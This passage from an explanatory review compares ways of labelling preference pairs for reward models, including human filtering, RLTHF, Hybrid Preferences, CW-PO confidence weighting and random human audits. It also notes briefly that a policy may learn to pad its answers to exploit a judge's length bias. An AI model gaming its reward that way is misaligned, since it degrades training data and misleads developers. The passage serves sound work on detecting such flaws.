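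Tests of a single round suggest that the human labels mattered most. Filtering new pairs with model judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts gave a score 0.9 points higher than using the judges without them. Liu and colleagues describe the amount of human work as modest.

The human labels were good partly because the annotators had help. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two outputs improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points, which could be noise. Showing annotators model-written notes about what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full procedure, which also gave them search engines and language models as tools, raised it to 3.2 points. Annotators had to make the final judgment themselves, but some of that gain may have come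 from the models they consulted. The cheapest human labels may not be worth buying, since labels from unaided annotators added little more than those from model judges.

More labels didn't make up for poor ones. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs left the reward model no better than the team's initial model. A model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which was almost nine times its size. Adding back the pairs that the filters had rejected, with their labels reversed, raised the final average from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels shouldn't have helped if those pairs had merely been close, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

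### Choosing which labels people should check

*RLTHF* (2025) sends people the labels most likely to be wrong. A general-purpose model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. *RLTHF* then uses the distribution of the reward model's scores on its own training data to find likely mistakes, which people correct before the next round. For example, a label is suspicious if the reward model, after training on it, still gives the rejected output a higher score. *RLTHF* claims to match the quality of full human labelling while avoiding most of the human work.

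This can catch a label that contradicts the judge's other choices. But if the judge always favors padded answers, its mistakes won't look unusual, which is also a weakness of Dr. DPO.

*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2024), learns which pairs to send to people. It predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and model labels, and chooses the mix with the best prediction. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, because a human label is worth buying only if it improves on the model's label. But learning to make these predictions requires a set of pairs that both people and a model have labelled, which adds to the cost.

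### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali and colleagues' method, CW-PO, asks people to label only a random part of the dataset. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small reward model on that part and used it to label the rest. They then trained a larger policy on the new labels, giving each pair a weight of

$$C=2\,\big[\sigma(d)-0.5\big]$$

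where $d$ is the difference between the small model's scores for the two outputs. The weight is 0.10 when the scores differ by 0.2, 0.46 when they differ by 1 and 0.91 when they differ by 3. Close pairs therefore hardly count.

The small models had as few as 125 million parameters, so labelling took very little compute. A reward model preferred the answers of the policy trained with human labels for 20 percent of the data to the starting model's on 70.3 percent of prompts, compared with 69.7 percent for ordinary DPO with human labels for all the data.

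This result isn't enough to show that the method beats full human labelling, because the difference is 0.6 points from a single run and no people judged the outputs. The starting models were also trained on different chosen outputs, so the two policies seem to have been compared against different models. In another comparison on Anthropic's data, a small OPT policy did worse with CW-PO and 30 percent of the human labels (69.9 percent) than with all of them (71.9 percent). A Qwen policy did better with CW-PO and 30 percent of the labels, at 75.2 versus 72.7 percent.

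The results are surprisingly close, given that the small model agreed with people on only 60 to 66 percent of pairs when trained on a fifth of the human labels. One likely reason is that the human labels were noisy too, and a model trained on thousands of them can average out some of their random errors.

Selecting clear pairs may explain much of the rest. Training the OPT policy on only the 30 percent of pairs where the small model was most confident gave an average score of 70.0 percent, compared with 66.7 percent using all of the small model's labels without weights and 65.7 percent using human labels for the same full set. Separating the effect of the labels from the effect of the selection would require training on human labels for the same 30 percent.

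### Does low confidence mark the mistakes?

Routing by confidence assumes that a judge makes most of its mistakes on pairs where it is unsure. That is true if the judge's only problem is random error on close pairs. CW-PO's results are consistent with this assumption, though they would look much the same if low-confidence labels were correct but uninformative. Other evidence is less favorable, since one judge described earlier was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

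Hartmann's study indirectly tests how well a model identifies cases where it needs help. GPT-5 could look up the Reddit discussion around a comment but was told to do so sparingly. It did this for only 14 of the 34 comments that Hartmann thought required it. Without that instruction, it looked up the discussion for 28 of the 34, but also for 78 comments that didn't require it.

Even if low confidence does mark errors, people may not be able to correct them. Consider 1,000 pairs of three kinds:

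| Kind of pair | Number | Judge's confidence | Judge's errors | Errors if people label them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in quality | 300 | Low | 120 | 105 |
| Clearly different | 600 | High | 30 | 30 |
| Worse output is padded | 100 | High | 80 | 20 |

Sending the 300 low-confidence pairs to people removes 15 errors. Sending them the 100 padded pairs would remove 60 errors at a third of the cost, but the judge's confidence scores don't flag those pairs. Having people label hard pairs, as VA-Judger did, makes sense when people can see differences that the judge misses. When the outputs are almost equal, it mostly replaces the judge's guess with a person's guess.

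### What a random human audit can find

A random audit can find the padded pairs because it doesn't depend on the judge's confidence. Suppose people label 200 pairs chosen at random from the 1,000, without seeing the judge's choices. In about 20 of these, the worse output will be padded. If the judge and the people err independently, the judge will choose the padded output and the people will choose the other in about 13 of those 20 pairs, while the reverse will happen in about one. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split.

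At $0.10 to $0.70 a label, this audit costs $20 to $140, regardless of the size of the full dataset. Once the developer knows about the problem, people can label the pairs with a large difference in length, or the developer can change the judge's prompt and audit it again. The developer should also repeat the audit as the policy changes, since a policy that learns to pad its answers will produce more of these pairs.

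The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. If the judge and the people disagree on 50 pairs and the judge chooses the longer output in about half of them, there is no sign of a length bias. To check for this bias, the developer has to think of length and sort the pairs by it. A mistake that affects one pair in a hundred would appear only about twice in a sample of 200, so a small audit can easily miss it.

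An audit by a second model is cheaper than a human one, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Hakimi and colleagues used one model to discard comments that weren't about immigration, then had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the discarded comments, and it found no mistakes. If the two models' errors were independent, this would suggest that fewer than 1 percent of the discarded comments were relevant. But both models could have missed the same slang or irony, and the researchers acknowledge that a human check would be stronger evidence.

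A specialist audited the human labels by relabelling 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The specialist agreed with the majority on 88 percent of all the comments and on 96 percent of those where the crowd had been unanimous. An audit of preference labels needs a similar check, because raters who share the judge's bias toward long answers won't expose it.

People can also reveal faults in the instructions. Hartmann's guidelines counted "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants called them generic, which fitted the guidelines' own definition of generic better. The models tended to follow the instructions as written. Hartmann revised the categories because of the participants' answers that had seemed to be mistakes. In a preference dataset, a model judge could apply a badly worded criterion consistently to a million pairs, and a human rater who keeps disagreeing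 with it might be the first sign of the problem.
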